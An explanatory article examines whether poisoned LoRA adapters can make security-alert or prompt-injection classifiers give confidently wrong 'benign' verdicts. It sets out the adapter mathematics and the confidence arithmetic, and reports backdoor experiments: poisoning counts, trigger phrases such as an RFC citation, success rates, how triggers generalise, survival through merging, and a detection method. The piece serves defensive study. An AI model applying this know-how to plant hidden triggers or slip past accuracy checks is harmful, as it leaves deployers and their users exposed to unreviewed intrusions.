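# Can manipulated LoRA-tuned models cause security breaches through confidently wrong predictions?

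## What is a LoRA adapter, and what does its confidence mean?

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fits a large pretrained model, called the base model, to one task by training a small set of extra weights, called the LoRA adapter. The base model's own weights stay unchanged. Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced the method at Microsoft in *LoRA* (2021), when retraining OpenAI's GPT-3 for a new task meant storing another full copy of its 175 billion weights. People now publish adapters for tasks ranging from code generation to security classification, according to Lelle's *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026).

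An adapter that sorts security alerts will sometimes be wrong, and someone who wants particular alerts ignored might try to alter it to mislabel them. This leads to a breach only if the altered adapter labels an attack as harmless, the model assigns that label a high probability, a system acts on the label without human review, and no other alert reveals the attack.

### The update

Language models consist largely of layers that multiply a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, W. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every entry of W. LoRA instead trains two thin matrices, B with r columns and A with r rows, and adds their product to W:

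W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

The rank r is a small number the trainer picks, and α is a fixed scaling constant (many authors omit the scaling and write W + BA). B starts as all zeros, so before training the adapted model behaves exactly like the base model.

For a layer with d_in inputs and d_out outputs, a rank-r adapter has r(d_in + d_out) weights. In a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, W has 16,777,216 weights, while a rank-16 adapter has 16 × 8,192 = 131,072, or 0.78% as many. Hu and colleagues adapted only two of the matrices in each attention layer of GPT-3, at rank 4, and cut the file stored for each task from 350 GB to 35 MB.

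A small adapter can still make a large change to a layer's output. BA has the same 4,096 by 4,096 shape as W and acts on every input that passes through the layer. Its low rank limits how varied the change can be, not how large. Adapters can also store a useful amount of information. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) reports that adapters trained on random sequences stored 2 to 3.4 bits per trained weight on a very small base model. If that rate carries over, the adapter for the one layer above could hold about 33 to 56 kilobytes, and a rule such as "anything containing this phrase is benign" should need far less.

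### How adapters travel

The company Hugging Face runs a public hub where people share models and adapters. According to the *Quicktour* for its adapter software, a published adapter consists of a settings file and a weights file. In the example given there, the weights file is 6.3 MB, while the full model is about 700 MB. According to Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* guide, the loading software reads the base model's name from the settings file, loads that model and applies the adapter to it.

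The user can keep the adapter separate from the base model and swap it for others, or merge the two by computing W + BA once and storing the sum. Merging adds no running time to the model. The merged file has the same shape as the base model's, so someone who receives only that file sees no sign of the adapter, though anyone with the original base weights can subtract them to recover the change.

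The hub held hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters by early 2026, according to *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (Liu, Je and colleagues, 2026). Quality control is limited. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) checked whether 80 random public adapters declared the same base model as the one under test and changed its weights by more than a trivial amount. Only 7.5% passed. An adapter made for a different base model fails the first check but can still work well on that model, so the other 92.5% are not necessarily defective. But one adapter the researchers had considered using was listed for Llama 3.1 although it was trained on Llama 3, and another changed the weights so little that it had no effect. The checks are designed to catch accidental faults, and the researchers say plainly that a backdoored adapter could pass them.

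Users usually cannot check an adapter's training data. Liu and colleagues collected 958 adapters for a single base model and had the weights but not the datasets. Tan and colleagues point out that the data are often clinical notes, customer conversations or proprietary code, which the owners would not publish. Disclosure is also rare for models in general, though adapters may differ. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an earlier survey of 159,000 Hugging Face models, which found that 14% had disclosed training datasets. The share is higher when models are weighted by downloads, but it is falling. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that models with disclosed training data received over 79% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025. Disclosure also doesn't prove what a model was trained on, since a producer who truthfully names a public dataset may still have added a few rows to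 it.

### From scores to a probability

A language model reads text and computes a score, or logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A developer can use it as a classifier by asking for a one-word verdict and comparing the scores of the label words. In rough outline, the model in Lelle's test case reads a user's prompt and generates INJECTION if the text tries to hijack an AI system, or BENIGN if it doesn't.

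The alternative is a classification head, a small added layer that outputs one score per class. In *Learning to Triage Vulnerability Reports from Program Analysis*, Ni, Sabino and colleagues (2026) used a single linear layer with two outputs, and in their LoRA runs they trained it together with the adapter. Hugging Face's software can save this layer with the adapter weights, so whoever makes the adapter may also make the layer that produces the final scores.

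When a model generates its answer as text, there must be a rule for output that contains neither label. Ni and colleagues asked untuned models for "Yes" or "No" and counted any answer without a "Yes" as not vulnerable, while Lelle counted unreadable output as an error. In a live filter, the first rule would treat garbled output as safe.

With two labels, the softmax function turns the scores z_benign and z_malicious into probabilities:

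p(benign) = e^(z_benign) / (e^(z_benign) + e^(z_malicious)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(z_benign − z_malicious))

The probability of "malicious" is the remainder. Both probabilities depend only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 gives the higher-scoring label 50%, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, a gap of 4 gives it 98.2% and a gap of 6 gives it 99.8%. The model's confidence is the probability of the label it outputs. When the labels are words, this formula ignores the rest of the vocabulary, so a model that gives BENIGN a 1% chance of coming next, MALICIOUS a 0.01% chance and other words the rest still counts as 99% confident.

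Stated confidence is a figure the model writes in its answer when a developer asks for one, as in "benign, 95% sure". The model generates the 95 as text, so it need not match the probability computed from the scores. A producer who trains an adapter on examples that all end in "99% sure" can expect the model to write that often. A system that reads the written figure can therefore act differently on the same alert from one that computes the softmax.

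### Whether 95% means 95%

Neither number is automatically a frequency. A classifier is well calibrated if, among the verdicts it gives with 95% confidence, about 95% are correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts N test predictions into bins by confidence and, for each bin k with n_k predictions, compares the share that were correct (acc_k) with the average confidence (conf_k):

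ECE = Σ_k (n_k / N) · |acc_k − conf_k|

Suppose a test set has 100 alerts. The high bin contains 80 verdicts with average confidence 0.97, of which 76 are right, so accuracy is 0.95 and the gap is 0.02. The low bin contains 20 verdicts with average confidence 0.65, of which 11 are right, so accuracy is 0.55 and the gap is 0.10. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.036.

A classifier can have a low ECE and still perform badly. If 65% of alerts are harmless, a model that labels every alert "benign" with 65% confidence has an ECE of zero but misses every harmful alert. ECE is also an average over the test set, so it does not reflect errors on a trigger that is absent from that set.

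### One alert, from log to decision

Triage means deciding which alerts a human analyst should see. In an invented example, a server in a company's finance department logs at 02:14 that the account "svc-backup" has started a script with a scrambled command line and then connected to an address it has never contacted before. A detection rule matches the entry and raises an alert. Software turns the alert into a short text and passes it to a base model with a LoRA adapter, which scores "benign" at 5.9 and "malicious" at 0.8. The gap of 5.1 gives a confidence of 99.4% in "benign".

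The company's closing threshold is 98%, so a "benign" verdict with at least that much confidence closes the alert, and everything else goes to an analyst. This alert closes, but an intruder had stolen the backup account's password. The verdict was a false negative, meaning a malicious event labelled benign. The opposite mistake, a harmless event labelled malicious, is a false positive, and it takes up an analyst's time.

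If the gap had been 2 instead of 5.1, the label would still have been wrong, but the confidence would have been 88% and the alert would have gone to a person, who might have caught the error. A 98% threshold requires a score gap of about 3.9. A false negative above that threshold is far more dangerous than one below it because no person reviews the alert.

Companies accept some risk of this kind because the models save analysts work. In a related task, Ni and colleagues studied 119 reports of possible software vulnerabilities that an analysis tool had flagged but could not confirm. At a setting meant to recover 90% of the exploitable ones, their best model spared analysts from reading 75% of the harmless ones. That target allows up to one in ten exploitable reports to go unread, even if nobody tampers with the model.

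Recall is the share of malicious items that the classifier flags, so it falls with every false negative. Precision is the share of flagged items that are malicious. Ni and colleagues kept their best model fixed and reweighted the test set, changing the ratio of vulnerable to harmless reports from about 2.6:1 to 1:4. F1, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.92 to 0.62, while recall stayed the same. A combined score like F1 can therefore fall even when the classifier misses no more attacks, and a rise in F1 would not reliably mean that it misses fewer.

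### Who alters the adapter, and what the deployer can see

Lelle sets out the threat model most directly. The attacker is the adapter's producer, who chooses the training examples and procedure, tests the result as often as needed, and writes the description on the hub. The producer cannot change the base model, which anyone can verify against a published hash, or the software that the deployer runs around the model. The deployer has the weights of both the adapter and the base model, knows the stated task, and can run any test input, but lacks the training data and does not know which phrase, if any, triggers bad behaviour.

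Other people could also manipulate an adapter, but with less control than its producer. Someone who slips examples into a company's training data controls neither the training run nor which adapter is deployed. An employee who swaps a finished file controls the weights but may never touch the data.

Lelle's producer also cannot insert text into a particular deployer's prompts, so someone has to get the trigger in front of the model before any breach. This may not be hard in alert triage, because intruders choose file names, email subjects and the names their programs send to web servers, and such fields can end up in the text of an alert. But a deployer who strips or rewrites those fields may block an attack that depends on a trigger.

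### Three ways to manipulate an adapter

Most of the research concerns backdoors, which are learned rules that produce the attacker's chosen output when a trigger is present and leave other behaviour nearly unchanged. Attackers usually plant them by poisoning, which means adding or changing training examples. Lelle took prompts labelled INJECTION, put a short reference to an internet standard in front of them and relabelled them BENIGN. The attacker aims to keep clean accuracy, the share of trigger-free inputs that the model labels correctly, high enough for the adapter to pass for one that hasn't been tampered with.

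In untargeted poisoning, the attacker flips training labels at random, with no trigger or chosen victim, and the adapter becomes less accurate overall. A deployer with a decent labelled test set has a fair chance of noticing, so the method is poorly suited to hiding a single intrusion, though it could still increase the number of missed attacks where nobody tests. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, mainly on BERT-large, which is older and much smaller than current language models. It found LoRA more vulnerable to random label flips but more resistant to backdoors.

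An attacker can also tamper with confidence alone. Multiplying both scores by three triples the gap between them but leaves the higher one higher, so every label stays the same. A wrong "benign" verdict with a gap of 1.5 has 82% confidence and goes to an analyst. With a gap of 4.5, it has 98.9% confidence and closes the alert. In work unrelated to attacks, Tan and colleagues saw small scores keep confidence low. One of their untrained base models had such small output scores that no token could get more than about a 2% probability until they added a single trainable multiplier.

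Accuracy, precision and recall don't reflect this inflation, since they depend only on the labels. A calibration test on ordinary data probably would detect it, because it affects every input. An attacker could avoid detection by tying the inflation to a trigger, which would make it part of a backdoor. To get past a 98% closing threshold, a backdoor has to both flip the label and create a score gap of at least 3.9 in favor of the wrong label anyway.

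## Can an altered adapter make chosen errors and still pass its tests?

An altered adapter can make chosen errors and still pass its tests, at least on a small classifier with a small test set. The clearest evidence comes from Lelle, who trained LoRA adapters to label prompts INJECTION or BENIGN and poisoned the training data for some of them. The base model was Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct, an open model with 1.5 billion weights. The training set held 546 labelled prompts and the test set 116, of which 60 were injections.

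The trigger was "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". (RFCs are the numbered documents that define internet standards.) To make each poisoned example, Lelle copied an injection, put the trigger in front and labelled the copy BENIGN. The original stayed in the data with its correct label, so the trigger was the only difference between two prompts with opposite labels. The adapter can easily fit both by learning that the trigger means BENIGN, while the ordinary examples preserve the rest of its behaviour. Training ran for 200 steps of 16 examples, or between five and six passes over the data, so 25 poisoned examples came up about 140 times in total.

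Each row below describes a single adapter.

| Poisoned examples | Clean accuracy | Injections caught without the trigger | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.7% | 91.7% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 96.6% | 95.0% | 1.7% |
| 25 | 95.7% | 91.7% | 100% |
| 50 | 94.8% | 90.0% | 100% |

The adapter with 25 poisoned examples, which made up 4.4% of its training set, and the unpoisoned adapter each got 111 of the 116 test prompts right. Both caught 55 of the 60 injections when the trigger phrase was absent, so a deployer who compared them on this test would have had no reason to prefer either. With the trigger phrase in front, the poisoned adapter missed all 60. The unpoisoned adapter missed five injections without the phrase and only one with it, so if anything the phrase made it more likely to flag injections.

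### How much the test can show

The samples are small. One prompt moves clean accuracy by 0.9 points, and chance alone can shift a score on 116 prompts by about 4 points either way, so poisoning may well have lowered accuracy slightly without the drop showing in the table. A deployer with the same test set couldn't detect such a drop either. The 60 successes in 60 attempts are also compatible with a true success rate of about 95%.

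The scoring rule also favours the attacker, because it counts unreadable output on a triggered injection as a successful attack. A triage system that sends unreadable output to an analyst would not let those injections through unreviewed. Unreadable outputs probably explain little of the result, because a separate series of tests, described as counting only outputs labelled BENIGN, also found a 100% attack success rate with the trigger at 25 and 50 poisoned examples.

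If the trigger is rare, an ordinary accuracy test of any size is close to useless for finding a backdoor. When the trigger appears in a share f of ordinary inputs, a random test of N inputs contains no example of it with probability (1 − f)^N. For a phrase that occurs once in a thousand inputs, a 116-item test has an 89% chance of containing no example, and a 3,000-item test has a 5% chance. But the larger test would contain only about three triggered inputs, and some of those would be harmless anyway. One or two extra errors would be hard to notice in a classifier that already gets about 4% of its inputs wrong. To find the backdoor, the tester has to add the trigger, or something close to it, on purpose.

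### Between 10 examples and 25

The table suggests a sudden jump between 10 and 25 poisoned examples. To examine that range, Lelle trained another 30 adapters, three at each count from 15 to 24, each with a different random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a training run).

| Poisoned examples | Average attack success rate | Standard deviation over three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 31.1% | 8.6 points |
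| 18 | 45.6% | 13.9 points |
| 20 | 72.8% | 17.1 points |
| 22 | 68.9% | 21.7 points |
| 23 | 91.7% | 2.4 points |
| 24 | 93.9% | 6.4 points |

The rise is steep but gradual, and midway through it two adapters with the same number of poisoned examples can differ a great deal. Lelle takes this to mean that some injections make more effective poison than others. That may be right, but each seed changed the choice of injections, the adapter's starting weights and the order of the training data together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered. Average clean accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 96.8% throughout, so the strength of the backdoor had no visible effect on it.

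The variation between training runs matters little to an adapter's producer, who can train several versions and publish one whose backdoor works, but someone who poisons another company's data gets only one training run and may end up with a backdoor that works a third of the time.

Lelle cites a similar finding from federated training, in which several organisations train one model without pooling their data. Poisoning less than 10% of the data was enough for attacks to succeed more than 85% of the time. Lelle's own experiments used only one task, one dataset and one length of training, so it is unclear how many poisoned examples an adapter trained on 50,000 security alerts would need. It might need the same small number as in those experiments, or the same 4% share, which would be 2,000.

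### Other base models

A larger base model was easier to backdoor. Lelle repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 7B, which has between four and five times as many weights as the smaller model, with the same data, trigger and rank. With five poisoned examples, the average attack success rate was 26% across three adapters, which ranged from 3% to 58%. The only adapter trained on five poisoned examples with the smaller model had a rate of zero. On the larger model, the average rose to 85% with 10 examples and 96% with 15, or 2.7% of the training set. Clean accuracy was 97% to 98%, slightly higher than on the smaller model.

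This result suggests that more capable models may not be better at resisting a few odd training examples. But it comes from only two model sizes in one family, and Lelle doesn't establish why it happens. A bigger model may simply need fewer examples to learn any pattern, including a bad one.

The attack was less dependable on Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta. Three adapters with 25 poisoned examples averaged 71% attack success. One never exceeded 30%, while the other two reached between 72% and 97%, depending on the adapter and which of two evaluations is used. Poisoning may also have slightly reduced clean accuracy, which averaged 98% for unpoisoned Llama adapters and 95% to 96% for poisoned ones, a loss of two to four test prompts. A deployer with a trusted adapter to compare against might notice this drop, but on 116 prompts it could also be chance.

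### What sets the backdoor off

An adapter trained on one trigger phrase may also respond to others. Lelle put 42 different phrases in front of the test injections. The Qwen 1.5B adapter with 50 poisoned examples responded mainly to "RFC", and the format of the citation mattered little. References to other RFCs worked 96% of the time, and RFC references without a section number worked 90% of the time. References to other standards in the same format, such as ISO 27001 with a section number, worked only 17% of the time. Rare phrases unrelated to standards worked 3% of the time.

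Weaker backdoors depended more on the exact trigger. With 20 poisoned examples, the exact trigger worked 53% of the time in this test, and other RFC references worked 26% of the time. With 25 examples, the rates were 100% and 92%.

The Llama adapters learned a different rule from the same training data and responded to "per". On the two adapters that learned the backdoor, phrases that began with lowercase "per" triggered it about 90% of the time or more, while phrases that began with anything else triggered it 6% to 10% of the time. The trigger in capital letters had almost no effect. Even "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", which Lelle had included as meaningless filler, worked 85% to 90% of the time, because the first token in Llama's version of "perfunctory" is the same "per".

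A backdoor this broad doesn't need the exact phrase, so it might survive a system that rewrites numbers or trims text. But ordinary users will sometimes trigger it by accident. An injection that happened to open with "per our last conversation" would probably get through the Llama filter without the attacker's help, and enough of these errors could lead someone to investigate.

A second trigger was a sentence of common English words claiming an administrator's authorisation. With 25 poisoned examples, three Qwen 1.5B adapters reached 67%, 82% and 90%, and close variants of the sentence worked somewhat less often. No other kind of phrase scored above 3%. A tester who tried dozens of plausible phrases on these adapters, but not that sentence or one much like it, would have found almost nothing. Knowing the base model would not have told the tester what to try, since Qwen learned a single word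 of one trigger but most of the other. Lelle suggests that a rare word such as "RFC" is easy for the model to pick up on, which fits the Qwen results but not those for Llama, which responded more to "per".

### Where in the model the rule sits

Lelle also looked for the part of the network that carries the backdoor. Each layer of these models has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward part, which then processes each word's numbers separately. Lelle ran the poisoned adapter on triggered injections, but at four neighbouring layers replaced the output of one matrix with what the clean adapter would have produced there. If that matrix is essential to the backdoor, the attack should fail.

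Swapping the last feed-forward matrix in layers 18 to 21 of the model's 28 cut the attack success rate from 73% to 3%. Swapping one of the attention matrices never brought it below 47%, whichever four layers were chosen. The backdoor therefore depends heavily on the feed-forward parts of the middle and later layers, at least in the one poisoned adapter tested. This is consistent with the adapter keeping its accuracy on clean inputs, since a rule that uses a limited part of the network is less likely to disturb the rest.

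The starting figure of 73% is odd because the test used a 25-example adapter that Lelle describes as saturated. Lelle attributes the lower score to the small sample of 30 prompts and to variation between seeds. But if this is the adapter that scored 60 out of 60, and the 30 prompts came from those 60, it should have scored 30 out of 30, so something other than sample size must have differed between the two tests. The drop from 73% to 3% is still large, but the 100% in the first table may be less stable than it looks.

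### LoRA against full fine-tuning

None of this shows that LoRA causes the problem. Lelle trained no fully fine-tuned models for comparison, and full fine-tuning on the same poisoned data might have been as bad or worse. Liang and colleagues compared the two methods, and they offer a theory of why LoRA was more robust than full fine-tuning to backdoors but less robust to random label flips.

The theory starts from the gradient, which is the list of small changes to the weights that would most quickly change the model's output on a given input. Take two inputs, x and x′. If their gradients point in similar directions, a training step on x′ will also shift the output on x. If they are at right angles, the step leaves x alone. The neural tangent kernel measures this overlap:

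K(x, x′) = ∇F(x)ᵀ ∇F(x′)

Here F is the model's output and ∇F its gradient with respect to the weights being trained.

Now consider one layer, and write h(x) for the n numbers it receives when the model reads x. In full fine-tuning, the layer's own weights add h(x)ᵀh(x′) to the kernel. In LoRA, B starts at zero, so at the first step a change to A has no effect on the output and only B can learn anything. B receives h(x) only after A has squeezed it down from n numbers to r. The layer's contribution becomes

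h(x)ᵀ AᵀA h(x′)

The n by n matrix AᵀA determines how much of the original overlap remains. Since A has only r rows, AᵀA removes the overlap along n − r of the n directions. Along the remaining r, it keeps about a third, given the usual random starting values for A. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and a rank-16 adapter, training can therefore act along only 16 directions, at about a third of full strength, while full fine-tuning can use all 4,096.

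Liang and colleagues connect this to the attacks. Someone planting a backdoor wants the triggered examples to teach a new rule without disturbing what the ordinary ones teach, so the two sets of gradients should be close to right angles. That is harder to achieve with fewer directions available, so the backdoor should be harder to plant. Someone who flips labels at random wants the bad examples to change the same weights as the good ones and spoil what they teach, which is easier when all the gradients share a few directions.

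Liang and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, LoRA's kernel is never larger than full fine-tuning's, and that two summary measures of the training process are smaller as a result. The step to real attacks is less rigorous because it relies on the intuition that a smaller kernel leaves too little room for a backdoor. Whether that holds depends on how much room a backdoor needs. A rule like "RFC means BENIGN" may need only one or two directions, in which case 16 directions are plenty.

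The theory's conditions also differ from those of real training. The kernel results hold exactly only for infinitely wide networks, where the kernel stays fixed throughout training. The main proof lets LoRA and full fine-tuning differ in just one layer, although an appendix extends it to all layers. In a real run, B moves away from zero and A changes too. Liang and colleagues predicted from their theory that the spread of A's starting values would affect resistance to both backdoors and label flips, but their experiments found a clear effect for backdoors and hardly any for label flips. They suggest that the weights had moved too far from their starting values for the prediction to hold.

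### What the comparison found

Liang and colleagues ran their main experiments with BERT-large on six language tasks with two possible labels, such as judging whether a film review is positive or whether two questions mean the same thing. They used rank-8 LoRA adapters and ran each experiment five times. The trigger was a short string of punctuation at the end of the text. On triggered inputs, LoRA did better than full fine-tuning by up to 30% on two of the datasets and about the same on a third. The backdoors did not visibly reduce either method's performance on ordinary inputs. Random label flips hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, only slightly on film reviews but clearly on some other tasks, and the gap widened as the share of flipped labels grew.

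LoRA had a smaller and less consistent advantage over full fine-tuning against four other kinds of backdoor. When the trigger was a writing style, accuracy under attack was 86% with LoRA and 75% with full fine-tuning. When the poisoned examples kept their correct labels, the figures were 92.4% and 91.8%. When the trigger was in the task instruction, they were 53% and 51%, so both methods did little better than guessing.

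In the comparison closest to current practice, Liang and colleagues poisoned 2% of the training data for Llama 3.2 3B, a text-generating model. They used three published backdoors meant to make the model answer requests it should refuse.

| Backdoor | Attack success, full fine-tuning | Attack success, LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 90.9% | 84.8% |
| Sleeper Agent | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| VPI | 86.9% | 84.8% |

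The attack succeeds slightly less often with LoRA in each comparison. The percentages fit a test of 99 prompts, which would make the differences six, four and two prompts. The table doesn't show how much the results vary across repeated runs. LoRA may well be somewhat harder to backdoor than full fine-tuning, but an attack that succeeds 85% of the time still works. The two sets of results therefore don't conflict. Lelle shows that LoRA adapters can carry a reliable backdoor, and Liang and colleagues show that fully fine-tuned models can carry a slightly more reliable one.

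### Does a higher rank make it worse?

Liang and colleagues tested LoRA ranks from 4 to 512 and found that backdoors worked better as the rank rose, which is consistent with the idea that LoRA's small number of directions protects against them. Random label flips did the most harm at low ranks, below about 16 on the film-review task. When backdoors are the concern, they advise choosing the lowest rank that still performs the task adequately. However, they trained the high-rank adapters at one-tenth the learning rate of the low-rank ones, so these differences may not be due to rank alone.

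Lelle varied rank on Qwen 1.5B with 25 poisoned examples and also found that the backdoor worked more often at higher rank. Three adapters at rank 8 averaged 52.8%, with little spread between them, while three at rank 32 all reached 100%. The 100% for rank 16 comes from the single adapter in the first table. The nearest figure with three seeds is 94% at 24 examples, which is still well above the rank-8 average. Clean accuracy was between 95% and 97% at every rank. The scaling factor α/r can't explain the result. Lelle kept α at 16, so the factor was 2 at rank 8 and 0.5 at rank 32, which should have helped the rank-8 backdoor if it had any effect.

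Rank 8 is still a weak defence, since half the triggered injections got through. More poisoned examples might raise that share, though nobody tested that here. The attacker also chooses the adapter's rank, not the deployer who downloads it.

Other experiments gave partly opposite results. Researchers inserted dates, country names or web-page tags into half of the training texts in one class, left all the labels unchanged, and trained LoRA classifiers on the result. They measured how much more accurate the classifiers were on test texts with the same insertions than on clean ones. A large gap means that the classifier relies on the inserted text. When the dates inserted into each film review amounted to a tenth of its length, the gap was about 11.5 points at rank 1 and 4 at rank 64, so the smallest adapters looked easiest to steer. When each review received just one insertion, the gap grew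 with rank for country names and tags, from under 1 point to about 3, but shrank slightly for dates.

Several differences in design could account for the disagreement over rank. Contaminating half of a class is far more than the 4% in Lelle's experiment. At that level the inserted text is one of the most useful clues in the training set, and a tiny adapter may have capacity to learn little else. The labels also matter, because an inserted date that always accompanies the correct label never conflicts with the meaning of the text, whereas a backdoor trains the classifier to follow the trigger when the two conflict.

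The way the gap is measured probably explains part of the difference between ranks. An insertion can only raise accuracy by correcting mistakes, so the gap can never exceed the classifier's error rate on clean text. A rank-1 adapter that makes more mistakes can therefore show a larger gap than a rank-64 adapter, even if both follow the inserted text equally closely. Results from longer training support this explanation. On a smaller model, the rank-1 gap fell from 20 points after 500 training steps to 5 after 30,000, when the rank-64 gap was 4. Some of the apparent weakness of low rank may therefore have been due to unfinished training.

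The two backdoor experiments more closely resemble an attack in which someone hides a phrase in a few percent of the training data, and in both, a higher rank made the backdoor stronger. The heavy-insertion results apply more to a company whose own data contains an accidental pattern, such as a log format that appears only in harmless alerts. None of these experiments compared LoRA with full fine-tuning.

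### Copied and merged adapters

Research on backdoored adapters slightly predates Lelle's work, although Lelle knew of no earlier experiments devoted to adapters from public hubs. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) studies attacks on openly published adapters, and *LoRATK* (2024) examines what happens when people share adapters freely. *LoRATK* is relevant here because its adapters generate text instead of choosing between two labels. One helped Llama 2 write code and another helped it solve mathematics problems, and each had a clean version and two backdoored ones.

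The backdoored adapters performed their advertised tasks about as well as the clean ones. On a programming test, the clean adapter scored 19.8% and the backdoored versions scored 22% and 19.4%. On mathematics questions, the clean adapter scored 30.2% and the backdoored versions scored 29.3% and 29.9%. Yet one backdoor cut the share of positive responses from 73% to 30% in the coding adapter and from 76% to 32% in the mathematics adapter. The other made the model insert the attacker's content 85% and 92.5% of the time with those adapters. *LoRATK* warns that a user who judged the adapters by their coding or mathematics scores would have kept them.

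A copy of a backdoored adapter has the same weights, so it behaves the same way on the same base model. Removing the original from the hub does not remove the copies. Merging the adapter into the base model also preserves the backdoor, apart from rounding, and a third party who publishes the merged model may pass on the backdoor without knowing it exists.

Combining several adapters is less predictable. If someone merges a backdoored adapter with a clean one, the new weights are

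W′ = W + λ₁B₁A₁ + λ₂B₂A₂

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much of each adapter goes in. At full weight, the backdoored adapter's whole change is still there, though the other adapter's change may interfere with it. At half weight, the change is half as large. Suppose that a triggered malicious alert would normally have a score gap of −4, well on the malicious side, and that the backdoor adds 10. The result is +6, or 99.8% confidence in "benign". If halving the weight also halves the backdoor's effect, the gap falls to +1. The label is still wrong, but the confidence is now 73% and the alert goes to an analyst.

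In the same example, a backdoor that adds less than 8 would fail, while one that adds 16 would survive with a gap of +4 and still clear a 98% closing threshold. Real networks are not this linear, but merging with clean adapters may still weaken a backdoor by accident. A deployer can't count on that, particularly if the attacker expects the merge. Liang and colleagues cite existing work on this kind of attack, a 2024 paper by Yin and colleagues on using LoRA to plant backdoors in merged models.

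## Are the wrong predictions confident?

The wrong predictions are probably confident when the backdoor is strong, but the main security experiments don't show this directly. Both Lelle and Liang et al. recorded the answers a poisoned model gave, but not the probabilities it assigned to them. The case for high confidence therefore rests on how training works and on studies that measured confidence in other LoRA-tuned models.

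### Why training widens the gap

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss. Language models and classifiers usually use cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the training label. With two labels, it depends only on g, the score gap in favour of the training label:

loss = −ln p = ln(1 + e^(−g))

The model gives the training label once the gap g is above zero. But the loss keeps falling as g grows, so training keeps widening the gap.

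| Score gap | Confidence | Loss | Pull towards a wider gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 3.9 | 98% | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The last column is the rate at which the loss falls as the gap widens, which equals 1 − p. Widening the gap from 2 to 5 changes no label but removes about 95% of the remaining loss.

The pull weakens as the gap grows, but it never reaches zero. In the simplest model, each training step widens the gap by a constant k times the pull. A gap that starts at zero then satisfies, after t steps,

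g + e^g − 1 = kt

By this formula, reaching a gap of 3.9 (enough for a 98% closing threshold) takes about six times as many steps as reaching a gap of 2. Reaching a gap of 5 takes nearly three times as many steps as reaching 3.9. Real training can be faster because AdamW, a common training algorithm, partly compensates for small gradients.

This pressure applies to every training example, but a trigger can make the model more confident than ordinary words can. Most words occur in both malicious and harmless texts, so the examples push the model toward different labels. Suppose a phrase is the only clue the model has, and 90% of the training examples that contain it are labeled benign. The loss is then lowest at 90% confidence, a gap of 2.2, because a wider gap would raise the loss on the other 10% by more than it lowers the loss on the 90%. If 99% are labeled benign, the best gap is 4.6.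 If all of them are, a wider gap always lowers the loss. This was true of Lelle's trigger, since every poisoned prompt that contained it had the label BENIGN.

Each training step on a poisoned prompt should also widen the gap a little for other prompts with the same trigger, because their gradients are probably partly similar.

The trigger still has to outweigh the rest of the text. If an injection has a gap of −4 without the trigger, the trigger must add 7.9 to reach 98% confidence in BENIGN. If the injection is subtle and starts at −1, the trigger needs to add only 4.9. So the same backdoor could produce high confidence on one attack and moderate confidence on another.

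### What holds the gap down

With few poisoned examples, the trigger's effect may be too small to outweigh the rest of the prompt. Lelle's weaker backdoors show this, as models with 15 poisoned examples in training still labeled most triggered injections malicious.

Early stopping can also limit the gap. The trainer measures the loss on held-out examples and keeps the version of the model with the lowest value. Wide gaps give confident mistakes a high loss (6.9 for a wrong answer at 99.9% confidence), so the held-out loss often starts to rise while the training loss is still falling. But the held-out examples normally don't contain the trigger, so early stopping limits how long the trigger's effect can grow only because it ends training on all examples, including those with the trigger.

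Label smoothing lowers the target probability for the training label. With two labels and a smoothing value of 0.1, the target is 95% for the training label and 5% for the other. A gap of about 2.9 between the two logits produces these probabilities, and any wider gap raises the loss. A model that settled at this gap would be 95% confident in its predictions, which is below a 98% threshold.

This protection largely disappears when the adapter outputs its label as a word, because smoothing then usually spreads the 10% over the whole vocabulary. With 32,000 tokens, the target is about 0.0003% for the opposite label and 90% for the training label, so the gap between their scores can grow to 12.6. Someone who computes confidence from just the two label words would get almost 100%.

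Whoever trains the adapter chooses all of these settings. The settings might restrain an attacker who slips examples into a company's training data, but a malicious producer can train for longer and leave the smoothing off.

### Backdoored models that write text

In *ConfGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured confidence directly in backdoored models that generate whole sentences. They found that these models write the attacker's text with unusually high and steady token probabilities. In ordinary writing, the probability of a model's top choice regularly drops when several continuations are plausible. These drops largely disappear in the attacker's text, a pattern that Wang and colleagues call sequence lock.

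One study used rank-16 LoRA to backdoor three chat models with seven or eight billion weights each. In 10% of the training examples, the answer was the attacker's text, a command that downloads a script and runs it. The five kinds of trigger were rare words, a particular sentence structure, and biblical, Shakespearean and poetic writing styles.

The detection rule is based on this pattern and flags an output as soon as more than ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 0.99. Each cell in the table shows the share of the attacker's outputs that the rule flagged, followed by the share of ordinary outputs that it flagged by mistake, both averaged over the five triggers.

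| Base model | Social IQa | UltraChat | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 99.8% / 9.4% | 99.7% / 3.8% | 97.7% / 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% / 1.7% | 99.3% / 5.3% | 97.0% / 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.7% / 1.4% | 98.8% / 6.0% | 94.1% / 18.6% |

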